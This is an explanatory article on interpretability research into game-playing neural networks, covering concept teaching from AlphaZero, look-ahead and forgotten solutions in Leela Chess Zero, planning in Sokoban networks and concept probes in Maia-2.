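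### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

In one puzzle, from early in a game, White has a bishop to bring into play. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural central square. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, and the only difference from the grandmaster's position is that Black's pawn now stands on h6.

That pawn matters several moves later. After some exchanges in the centre, Black moves a knight so that the bishop behind it attacks White's queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight, Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. White has given up a queen for only a knight and a bishop, but stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

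A second puzzle for the same concept looks different. White makes a quiet queen move and can later sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king to open the position. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term or defensive ends, often while improving the placement of White's pieces. Strong players know each of these elements, and the novelty is supposed to be the combination. One grandmaster called the key idea in the second puzzle useful but "not natural". That player solved none of this concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it.

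The team admits that it is not obvious what the two positions have in common, or why their shared features should count as one concept. To understand this better, it graphed how the concepts it found relate to ones that people have already named. This concept was linked to White's space and to recapturing pieces, which fits both positions but would also fit a great many other chess plans. Another concept involves moving pieces from one side of the board to the other. In the example for that concept, most players would keep attacking the king with a rook, while AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup on the opposite side.

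The team suspects that AlphaZero differs from people more in when it applies basic ideas than in the ideas themselves. Human players learn early which principles apply to which kinds of position, but AlphaZero learned without that instruction. It gives less weight to material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

### Did the players learn the concepts?

The analyst on Lichess doubts that missing concepts explain the players' mistakes. Grandmasters know about provoking weaknesses, but to choose the bishop move for AlphaZero's reasons they would have to foresee a queen sacrifice several moves later and judge the resulting position correctly. They may have failed because AlphaZero calculates better. This plausibly explains the low scores in the first phase, but it explains the improvement less well, because studying a dozen or so solutions is unlikely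 to make a grandmaster calculate much better.

However, practice and expectation could explain the improvement. After seeing a dozen surprising answers, a player may start to distrust natural moves and look for strange ones, which would help on any puzzle the team selected in the same way. The team accepts that this priming may account for part of the gain, but argues that players at this level already search for hidden ideas routinely, so a few examples should influence them less than weaker players. It also notes that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that players may sometimes have overthought them. Random assignment prevents a systematic bias in difficulty, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one easy puzzle can make it look as if a player learned the concept.

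In the experiment with networks, some students trained on random AlphaZero positions as a control. The experiment with people had no such control, though some grandmasters could have trained on random positions too. The team could also have tested each player on puzzles from another player's concepts, without recruiting anyone else. If players improved as much on those puzzles as on their own, that would have pointed to priming rather than to learning the concepts, whereas a smaller improvement would have pointed to the concepts. At least one of the four players, Kramnik, was already familiar with AlphaZero's style because he had studied its games for McGrath and colleagues.

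The team calls the study a proof of concept and says firmer conclusions would need a larger one. Other researchers could run that larger study on people, because the puzzles are public. The search for concepts is harder to repeat, because AlphaZero's code and games remain private.

Schut and colleagues never asked players to recognise a concept, which would be a more direct test. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model teach a superhuman chess concept through conversation, examples and quizzes. Researchers would then show the learner new positions and count how often they correctly predict whether the concept is present. This would work even for a concept that has no name. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that some models can now explain their actions in English, which could make the lessons easier to follow. But a convincing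 explanation may not describe how the model chose its move, and Ciancarini and Pareschi found only five studies that checked this.

### Learning from superhuman programs outside the laboratory

Players have also had years to study neural-network engines on their own. In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) analysed more than 11.6 million decisions that elite players made between 1985 and 2021. The quality of play rose fairly steadily over the period, and they found no significant effect from the arrival of neural-network engines. The data end only about three years after Leela Chess Zero made this kind of engine widely available, so the study could have missed a slower effect. Still, access to a stronger engine does not seem to have been enough to change the best players' quality of play quickly.

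The evidence from Go is stronger. According to Bilalić and colleagues, one study found that the quality of players' moves had been fairly stable until a free neural-network program came out in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. Another found that Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* also cites a marked increase in new opening ideas in human games between 2018 and 2021.

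These Go players learned by studying a program's moves and evaluations, without anyone extracting concepts from its activations. Their progress makes it more plausible that AlphaZero could teach grandmasters something, but it doesn't show that the concept vectors would teach them more than ordinary study of its games. In all these cases, people applied what they learned to the same game the program played. Schut and colleagues' student networks also played chess, and nobody tested AlphaZero's concepts of manoeuvring or sacrifice on any other task.

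## Does Leela Chess Zero look ahead without searching?

In some sharp positions, Leela Chess Zero's network chooses its move partly by using information about a move it would play later. Jenner and colleagues showed this by studying the network without its external search, changing its activations and measuring the effect on its choice. The mate-threat probe in AlphaZero had only hinted at something similar, without this kind of intervention. Their results show that the squares of future moves affect the network's choice, but it is less clear whether the network works those moves out or recognises long patterns from its training.

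Look-ahead here means using a representation of a future move to choose the present one. Search also requires comparing several possible lines of play. In their online account of the project, Jenner and colleagues suggest that a network might look ahead without searching, for example by examining one promising line and falling back on some safe move if that line fails.

### The network and the puzzles

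The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. Each layer has 24 attention heads. Each head computes a weight for every one of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of squares, which sets how much one square's activations draw on the other's. The network scores a move using only the final activations on the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares those moves involve, so they looked there.

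The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. Each puzzle has a single winning move and comes with its principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the 3rd move is the solver's second turn.

Many of these puzzles are easy to solve by rule of thumb, so the team discarded any in which a much smaller network, with 390,000 weights, gave one of the solver's moves a probability above 10%. The team kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was one obvious line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, passed.

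These filters produce an unusual sample. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the square the solver just moved to, often because the solver has sacrificed a piece there.

In one such puzzle, White checks the king on h8 by moving a knight to g6. Black must take the knight with the h7 pawn, which opens the file in front of the king, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4, the target square of the 3rd move, should influence its choice of the 1st move, whose target square is g6.

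### Patching one square at a time

Activation patching needs a second position, so the team generated hundreds of small changes to each puzzle by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept a change only if Leela's probability for the winning move fell below 10% while the small network's output barely changed. In the knight puzzle, the change affects h6, which lies between h4 and the black king, so a piece there would block the mate.

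The team then patched activations from the changed position into the original puzzle, one square and one layer at a time. In the early layers, the changed square has the largest effect because the two inputs differ only there. In the late layers, the first move's target square has the largest effect, as expected from the way the network scores moves. Neither result shows whether the network looks ahead.

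The middle layers are more informative. Patching the 3rd move's target square in layer 10 lowers the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares other than these three in each puzzle lowers the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take a move from 50% to 37%. This difference makes it unlikely that the 3rd move's square matters by coincidence.

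The target square of the second move, Black's reply, has no comparable effect on its own. Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation. Removing information about it may also do no harm to White's move, since a sacrifice looks no worse when the network lacks Black's best answer.

### How the information gets back to the present move

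If the information about the rook move is on h4, it must reach g6, where the network scores the knight move. Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights is the one that carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's. They describe this as moving information backward in time.

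They then set that weight, one of about 1.5 million such weights in the network, to zero. This lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. In most of the puzzles, though, the effect of removing the single weight was below 1.5, so the network presumably has other ways to find the winning move.

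Other heads seem to help work out what a future move would achieve. Their weights closely follow the legal moves of one type of piece. A knight head, for example, connects squares a knight's move apart. By inspecting the weights, the team identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among the network's 360 heads. A rook head could help find what a rook would attack if it stood on h4.

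To test this, the team blocked the information leaving the 3rd move's target square, but only in the heads that matched the piece making that move. In the knight puzzle, that would mean blocking information from h4 in the rook heads. The connection from h4 to the rook's starting square would stay open, so the network could still represent the move but not its consequences. The experiment used only puzzles with lines longer than three moves, so that the 3rd move had consequences to analyse. In 60% of them, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

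### Reading the future move with a probe

These interventions show that the 3rd move's target square matters, but not that the network marks it as the square of a future move. The team therefore trained a probe that scores pairs of squares, much as an attention head does. Given the 1st move's target square t, it assigns every square y on the board the score

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

where h_y and h_t are the activations on the two squares, U and V each reduce 768 activations to 32 numbers, the dot means multiplying those numbers in pairs and adding up the results, and c is a constant. Training sets U, V and c. In the knight puzzle, t is g6, and the probe is right if h4 gets the highest score. A second probe of the same form predicts where the piece comes from.

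The probe reaches its 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% on the random network. Such high accuracy is possible only because, after filtering, Leela solves all the remaining puzzles and the opponent's reply in them is nearly forced. Otherwise there would often be no single third move to predict.

Erik Jenner, who led the project, told the podcast host Filan in episode *38.3* that the probe alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret, while the interventions are more robust but less obviously about future moves. A steering result would be more convincing than either, but the team did not make Leela choose a different move by adding a direction for a different future. Subtracting the probe's direction often harms Leela's play, but so do other changes to the activations.

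The effects also vary between puzzles. Jenner told Filan that they tend to be large where they occur, but that some puzzles show none. They are generally weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the opponent replies on a different square. In those puzzles, the single weight in L12H12 matters less than the head's other weights combined, so the head may have a different function there. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports the same signs of look-ahead in positions where Leela computes the winning move but then plays another.

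A newer and larger Leela network seems to use a similar mechanism. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) split the computation in every layer into sparse features and traced which ones affected the choice of move. In a puzzle with the same knight sacrifice on g6, one group of features represents the rook's attack from h4, and a feature in layer 14 carries this information back to g6. Other features represent the h7 pawn's protection of g6, so the network also encodes that Black can take the knight. This trace gives more detail than a single attention head can, but it covers only one position.

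### How far ahead does it look?

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues but looked for evidence of the 5th and 7th moves, which are the solver's third and fourth turns. Patching the 5th move's target square has a noticeable effect in most kinds of five-move puzzle. The effect is small for the 7th move, and a probe for its target square does only slightly better than one trained on a random network. The 7th move is therefore probably close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

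Cruz also sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, and found that the effect of patching the 3rd move's target square varies by type. The effect is largest in 112 puzzles. The knight sacrifice is one of these, because White and Black both move to g6 and the rook then goes elsewhere. The effect is smaller in 123 puzzles, where all three moves land on different squares, and smallest in 122 puzzles, where the solver's second move lands where the opponent has just moved, as in a recapture.

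The 5th move follows the same rule, relative to the two moves before it. Its target square matters a great deal in 11223 puzzles, where the last three moves repeat the pattern of a sacrifice. It matters moderately in 11234 puzzles and very little in 11233 puzzles. L12H12 behaves similarly, and in 11223 puzzles it carries information from the 5th move's target square to those of the 3rd and 1st moves.

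The network therefore seems to reuse some of the same mechanisms at different distances, which would not be expected if it had learned a separate response for each kind of combination. But the rule has exceptions, such as L12H12 in 12334 puzzles, and it holds only partly for the 7th move. The heads are also somewhat specialised. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and L12H17, another head in the same layer, matters more when it does not.

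Cruz's probes could also predict the opponent's moves from the activations, although patching the squares of those moves had little direct effect. The 4th move was harder to predict than the 5th, even though it comes sooner. Perhaps the network represents the opponent's moves less directly, in a way that patching a single square would miss.

### Does the network compare different lines?

To look for signs of search, Cruz needed puzzles with two plausible lines. Leela had to give each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and be confident about how both lines would continue. The solver's pieces also had to land on four different squares, so that patching a square from one line would not disturb the other. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met these and several other conditions.

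Patching the 3rd move's target square in either of the two lines often made Leela more likely to play the 1st move of the other, so the network seems to process the continuations of both. L12H12 also appeared to carry information back within each line without mixing the two. The effects were small, though, and the largest group of puzzles that Cruz plotted had only 111 positions.

However, Leela could produce the result Cruz observed by evaluating A and B independently, without comparing the lines. Its final step converts the scores of all the legal moves into probabilities that add up to 1, so anything that lowers the score of one move raises the probability of the others.

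Lin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They took the 100 most influential features for each of a position's two most likely moves, then divided the number of features in both sets by the number in either. This overlap averaged 7%, but only 1.6% in positions where the network strongly preferred one move. Random sets of features would overlap by 0.17%, so the moves share some computation, but most of it is separate. The network's design makes this separation more likely, because it scores each move from the squares where that move starts and ends.

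Jenner told Filan about positions with two ways to start a mating attack. When the team intervened on the first move of one attack, the network still estimated that it was winning. When they intervened on both first moves, the estimate dropped by more than the two separate effects combined. The network seemed to compute that either attack was enough to win, which would be closer to search than anything in the published experiments. However, the team tried this on only a handful of positions and did not test it systematically.

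The experiments also cannot determine in which direction the network works. Jenner told Filan that it might start with an attractive checkmate and find a move that prepares it, or start with possible moves and evaluate what would follow each one.

### Could learned patterns explain the results?

A commenter on Jenner and colleagues' online account argued that Leela may only be recognising patterns that span several moves. The network could learn that a knight sacrifice on g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, another white piece covers g8 and a white rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it could also learn that the sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 to block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4.

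A network that had learned patterns would also depend on h4, because the pattern works only if the rook can go there. Patching would therefore have much the same effects on it, and a probe might find the rook's destination in it as well. On this view, the important question is how the network computes that information. A general procedure would play through the moves and assess the result, so it could handle a combination that never appeared in training. A network that had learned patterns would need many versions of each one in its training data, and it would miss a defence that never occurred there.

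The critic later tried to distinguish between the two explanations using Leela's value output. If Leela picks the first move of a mating line because it has found the mate, its value output should also indicate a near-certain win. The test used chess problems that composers had designed to be hard to guess and that differ from positions in ordinary games. After removing problems with unusual rules, faulty solutions or more than one winning move, the critic had 1,895 left, of which 1,274 were checkmates in fewer than ten turns for White.

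Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. Overall, it solved longer mates more often than shorter ones. People find longer mates harder because they have more to calculate, and they should also be harder for a network that has to follow the line to its end. Leela's estimate of White's chance of winning was about 40% in the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% in the problems it missed. When White had far fewer pieces than Black, the estimate fell to almost zero, even in problems where Leela chose the winning move.

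These estimates are good evidence that Leela usually had not found the mate in these problems. The critic concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of the network's strength, but accepted that it might occasionally contribute.

Jenner replied that the problems were probably too hard for Leela, which may often have picked the right first move because it looked natural. His team had removed such cases by discarding puzzles that a much weaker network could solve. He agreed that look-ahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength, but did not think results on one unusual set of problems could rule out a larger role. This is a fair reply to the conclusion but not to the original objection, because a weaker network may simply have learned fewer patterns.

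The relation between length and difficulty is also weaker evidence than it seems. The critic suggested that composers may put more surprising first moves into short problems, which would make those harder to guess. Lin and colleagues found the opposite trend on checkmate puzzles from Lichess, where their newer Leela network, without external search, solved 99.6% of mates in one, 89.0% of mates in three and 70.7% of mates in five. Limited look-ahead would produce this trend, but learned patterns could too, since long combinations vary more and a network's training will have included fewer examples of each.

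Jenner also questioned whether patterns and look-ahead are sharply divided. A network might learn only that a bishop can block a rook's checkmate on h4. It might instead apply the same knowledge anywhere on the h-file, to any checkmate by a rook, to checkmates by a bishop, or even to a trapped queen. Each step makes the mechanism more general, and there is no obvious point at which it turns from a pattern into a procedure. Jenner guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, with most of its weights storing knowledge and patterns. The same attention heads work across many positions, which is evidence for something more general.

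The critic did not accept this, because people calculate by changing the position in their heads one move at a time, which the critic regarded as a different process from recognising a pattern, however broad. For Leela, though, the disagreement is partly about what to call a mechanism that both sides expect to be a mixture. Cruz also says the experiments cannot determine whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

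The critic proposed a more decisive experiment. Researchers would train a network both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, but remove one tactical idea from the checkmate examples while leaving it in the examples of good moves. A network that looked ahead could still find the mate by playing through moves it already knew, while one that relied on patterns should fail because it had never seen that idea lead to a forced mate. Jenner expected a network to pass if the missing idea was narrow, but was much less sure about a broad one. The result would therefore measure how general the network's knowledge is, which is more useful to know than whether its method should be called look-ahead.

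### Planning in networks that play Sokoban

The evidence for planning is clearer in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The networks learned by trial and error and weren't given a model of the game for trying out moves. Each has three layers, which it runs three times before every action, and it keeps its activations from one action to the next. Such a network can therefore continue working on a plan if it waits, unlike Leela, which computes each move in a single pass through 15 layers.

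Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for planning. The network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and use them to choose its actions. This standard is stricter than the one for look-ahead, because representing one future move is not enough to meet it.

The team trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the raw input. When the team drew the predictions as arrows on the grid, the arrows usually formed connected paths from the boxes to the targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

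In some levels, the network first planned an obvious route that a wall blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The team takes this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans, though this evidence comes from selected examples. The team also had the network stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels. The probes' predictions became more accurate during the wait, so the plan was improving before the player had moved.

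Bush and colleagues then used the probe directions to replace one plan with another, which nobody has done with Leela's probe. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a longer one. They added the probe direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and one for a direction of travel to the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the level by the longer route. As a control, they used random directions of similar size.

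| Layer changed | Player takes longer route: probe directions | Player takes longer route: random directions | Box takes longer route: probe directions | Box takes longer route: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for the random directions varied widely between trials, so their averages are imprecise, but the probe directions worked better in every case. The probe directions also produced a particular alternative, not just worse play, which makes this a stronger result than the drop in log odds when Jenner and colleagues disturb a future move in Leela.

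*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a similar network's plan predicts its actions about 50 steps in advance. It also found that the player sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network more time to compute, and that training rewards this.

A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains how such a network builds the plan. The network has 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square of the grid. The team found that 59 of them store parts of the planned path. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. The team tested this by erasing what some channels remembered from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%,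 while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

The channels also gave better control over the network than probes did. Changing the channels for box movements made the network take a different action in 86.3% of attempts, compared with 82.5% using probe directions. For the player's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the gap to the probes giving some weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. Leela's probe could have the same weakness.

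The weights that connect the channels show how the network plans. Some extend a path by one square in its current direction, and others let it turn. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same weights pass back along the path until the bad section disappears and another route can replace it. If two routes remain for the same box, the network compares them, and the stronger one suppresses the weaker. In one level, both routes stayed active when the team removed the connections responsible for this suppression.

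The network applies these weights identically at every square, so they do not depend on a particular arrangement of walls and boxes. The team used this to make a network trained only on 10 by 10 grids solve a 40 by 40 level, multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 so that longer paths would remain stable. Memorised routes could not be extended to a larger grid this way. But the procedure is defined in terms of grid moves, walls and boxes. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a less specialised network would learn to plan in a less convenient environment.

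## Does a chess network always play the best move it has found?

No, Leela's network sometimes ranks a winning move first in its middle layers but then plays a safer one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (first posted in 2025 and since revised), Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek found thousands of such cases. They used the same network as Jenner and colleagues, and the signs of look-ahead that Jenner's team reported also appear in these positions. So a mechanism can be real and active without determining what the network does.

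### Reading a move from every layer

Leela normally scores moves only from its final activations. To find out which move scores highest at an earlier layer, the team used the logit lens, which passes that layer's activations to the output layer as if they were final. They zeroed out everything the later layers would add, but kept the rescaling that Leela applies in each layer because the output layer works with activations on that scale.

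The logit lens needs no training, unlike a probe. Researchers can also train a separate decoder for each layer, but they usually train it to reproduce the network's final output. Such a decoder would tend to hide the disagreements the team was looking for.

To check that the readings were meaningful, the team ran a tournament in which each player used the moves read from a different layer, numbered 0 to 14. Playing strength rose from a rating of 351 for the input, before the first layer, to 993 after layer 5 and 1,082 after layer 10. It then climbed steeply to 1,356 after layer 12, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network, with the last layer alone adding about 600 points.

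Until about layer 12, each layer's ranking of the moves has little relation to the final ranking. In one puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two by sacrificing a knight on g3. The early layers favour captures, and the sacrifice first ranks top at layer 6, with a probability of 27%. A losing queen check ranks top at layers 9 and 10, and a rook move does at layer 12. The sacrifice then returns to the top and finishes at 88%.

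### Solutions that disappear

In other puzzles, an earlier layer favours the best move but the final output does not. In one, Black can force checkmate in two, starting with a queen capture on f1. The network gives that move a probability of 88% at layer 12, 31% at layer 13 and 6% in the final output, which favours moving the queen back to c8.

The team calls these "forgotten puzzles". It selected them with filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, except that the right first move had to be ranked first at some earlier layer but not at the final one. Leela also had to give each of the solver's later moves a probability of at least 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so it could complete the combination if someone else started it. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The team saw the same kind of forgetting in other Leela networks but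 ran its further tests on only one network.

Some of these solutions could be accidental, since a move has many chances to rank first at some point in the network. But in 3,781 of the puzzles (44%), the right move still ranked first after layer 13. Each layer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part, which processes each square separately. In 63% of the puzzles, the right move ranked first after the last layer's attention part, so that layer's feed-forward part must have displaced it.

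The team then repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the target square of the 3rd move again had an unusually large effect. Cutting the single connection in L12H12 that carries information back from that square lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of these puzzles, much as it did in solved ones. Probes identified the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

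These results show that look-ahead is present, but they don't establish that it produced the solution in the earlier layers. To test that, the team took 2,068 puzzles in which the network showed signs of look-ahead and ranked the winning move first after layer 13, but later dropped it. Cutting the L12H12 connection removed that move from first place in 30% of them, while cutting all the head's other connections did so in 10%. Also cutting a similar connection in another head raised the 30% to 44%. The remaining puzzles may rely on routes nobody has found, or on the learned patterns that critics of the look-ahead interpretation propose instead.

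### What the value output adds

Leela's value output gives a second way to compare moves. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it gave the player a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move Leela preferred.

Across the forgotten puzzles, the value output gives the player an average winning chance of 21.6% before the right first move and 75.6% after it. In one of these puzzles, White can win the black queen by sacrificing a rook. The value output gives White a 72% chance of losing before the sacrifice and a 99.5% chance of winning after it. The two outputs are therefore consistent for the same position, since neither reflects the win until the first move is played.

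The value output is low beforehand because it reflects how the network itself would continue. If it were perfectly consistent, its estimate for a position x would be

V(x) = Σ pₘ V(x after m)

where pₘ is the policy probability of move m. For the forgotten puzzles, the right side of this equation gives a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the 21.6% that the value output gives directly. The right move has an average probability of 16.9%, and the chance of winning after it is about 75.7%, so it contributes 0.169 × 0.757, or 12.8 percentage points. More than half of the estimated chance of winning thus comes from a move that the network will not choose.

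### Does a habit of safe play override the solution?

The forgotten solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of the puzzles, and its first move is usually a check, a capture or both. In 68% of them, Leela replaces that move with a quiet one. The team therefore suspected that training had given the network a general preference for safety, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

They measured this preference with Stockfish's terms for king safety and threats. For a concept c, a layer's preference is the average change in c over all legal moves, weighted by the probabilities the layer gives them:

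preference = Σ pₘ [c(x after m) − c(x)]

If a layer gives 80% probability to a move that raises king safety by 10 points and 20% to one that lowers it by 30, its preference for king safety is 8 − 6 = 2. Over 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. The late layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

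To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, the team calculated which small change in a layer's activations would most increase the network's final preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They averaged this direction over ordinary positions rather than puzzles, and subtracted it from every square's activations at layer 13. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Random directions helped much less.

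This is good evidence that less cautious play restores many of the lost moves, but puzzles are a favourable test. Their solutions are often sacrifices and forcing moves, so almost any push towards aggression should help. With the same steering, the network solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had solved before. It also solved 34% of the puzzles for which no layer had found the full solution, so the steering does more than restore moves the network had already found.

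The team tried to separate caution from simply avoiding captures, checks and sacrifices. Concepts that distinguish these types of move did tend to work better for steering, but three of the four safety-related concepts worked better than this trend predicted. The concept for the opponent's threats exceeded the prediction by the most. How the network's weights produce the cautious preference is still unknown.

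### Did training ask for the wrong move?

Leela's policy is trained to imitate its external search, not to solve puzzles. If the search had also favored safe moves in these positions, the network would only have been doing what it was trained to do.

The team checked by running the search on each forgotten puzzle with the settings from Leela's training. On average, 93.1% of the search's trials went to the right move, and that move received the most trials in 99.4% of the puzzles. Training would therefore have pushed the network toward playing it. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the choice at layer 13 was closer to the search's result than the final output was, so the last layer made the network worse by its own training standard.

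For nearly all the forgotten puzzles, this rules out a faulty training target. The remaining explanation is that these exact positions probably never occurred in training, and the network applied a preference that had worked in other positions. Training adjusts one set of weights to reduce the average error over many positions, so a preference that often helps can persist even if it occasionally fails. The last layer does help in the puzzles that Leela solves, where its output is closer to the training target than layer 13's choice about 93% of the time.

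When Leela plays as a complete engine, the external search corrects most of these errors. The table shows how often the engine finds the right move in forgotten puzzles as the search examines more positions, with move probabilities taken from either the last layer or layer 13.

| Search limit (positions) | Solved using the last layer | Solved using layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
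| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

When the policy gives the right move a low probability, the search takes longer to try it, but the value output then usually reflects how good the new position is. Using layer 13 everywhere would be a poor remedy, though, because with a limit of one position it finds the right move in only 76.7% of the puzzles that the full network solves.

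### Tracing a checkmate that the network doesn't play

Lin and colleagues examined a single failure in more detail. Their network, a larger Leela model, finds nearly every checkmate in one move, but they chose a position where it misses one. White can checkmate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7.

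To trace the cause, the team needed to split both parts of every layer into sparse features. Transcoders do this for the feed-forward parts. For the attention parts, the team trained sparse attention modules, in which each feature has one activation per square:

aᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w · hⱼ)

Here hⱼ holds the activations on square j, w picks out one kind of information from them, and Aᵢⱼ sets how much of it reaches square i. Each term in the sum shows what square j contributed to square i. Every module has 16,384 features, of which about 30 are active on any square.

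The team tested its descriptions of some features with rules that a program could check. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit the rule. Recall is the share of rule-fitting squares on which the feature is active.

| Description of the squares where the feature should be active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
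| A square that the player's own knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| A square where the player's queen or rook can give check | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| A square where the enemy queen threatens checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The simplest descriptions fit almost perfectly, but those for tactical ideas are less accurate. A single feature with low recall is not the network's complete detector for checkmate threats, though the network may still capture the idea through several features that each cover some of the cases. The modules also only approximate the original layers, and in some layers they leave a substantial part of the variation in the activations unexplained.

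In the checkmate position, the network's features encode the relevant facts. The queen can safely capture on h7 because a white bishop on d3 protects that square. Three attention features carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7, and cutting those connections lowers the probability the network assigns to the checkmate move from 28.8% to 23.4%. A black rook on f7 would defend h7 if a black knight on g7 were not in the way. Another feature marks the squares this rook covers, and it is active on g7 but not on h7. Copying its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, lowers the probability of the checkmate move to 9.3%.

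The problem is a white pawn on g2, which has no bearing on the checkmate. Removing the pawn from the board raised the probability of the winning move to 91.7%. Leaving it there but switching off, on that square only, a first-layer feature that detects the player's own pawns raised the probability to 90.6%. The close match is strong evidence that the network's response to this pawn keeps it from choosing the checkmate.

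Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes White's position seem secure. It protects the queen on h3, and switching off the pawn feature weakens a later feature associated with exchanging protected queens. But suppressing that later feature raised the probability of the checkmate by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 62 points for switching off the pawn feature. The evidence that the pawn is the cause is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how it affects the choice of move.

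The network mostly processes candidate moves in parallel, as the small overlap between their features already suggested. The team also tested this by switching off features one at a time. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, this changed later features behind the same move by 67% on average, but those behind the other leading move by only 1.8%. In the later layers, the important features become concentrated on the squares where a move starts and ends. This arrangement could let the features behind a good move stay active even when another move gets a higher score.

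### Weak play without lost concepts

Leela is meant to play as well as it can, whereas the Maia networks are meant to imitate people at a chosen rating, including their mistakes. Researchers can therefore ask whether a concept present in Maia at high ratings disappears at lower ones.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied this in Maia-2, which has eleven rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. They collected over a million positions in which the network blunders at the lowest setting but plays the best move at some higher setting and at every setting above it. They trained probes for 172 yes-or-no concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. In 93.6% of the positions, the best move deals with at least one of these concepts that the blunder does not.

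The probes were about 96% accurate at every rating. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across ratings was only 0.57 percentage points, and probes trained at one rating also worked at the others. A probe for a threat to the queen would therefore detect the threat about equally well whether or not the network's next move responded to it.

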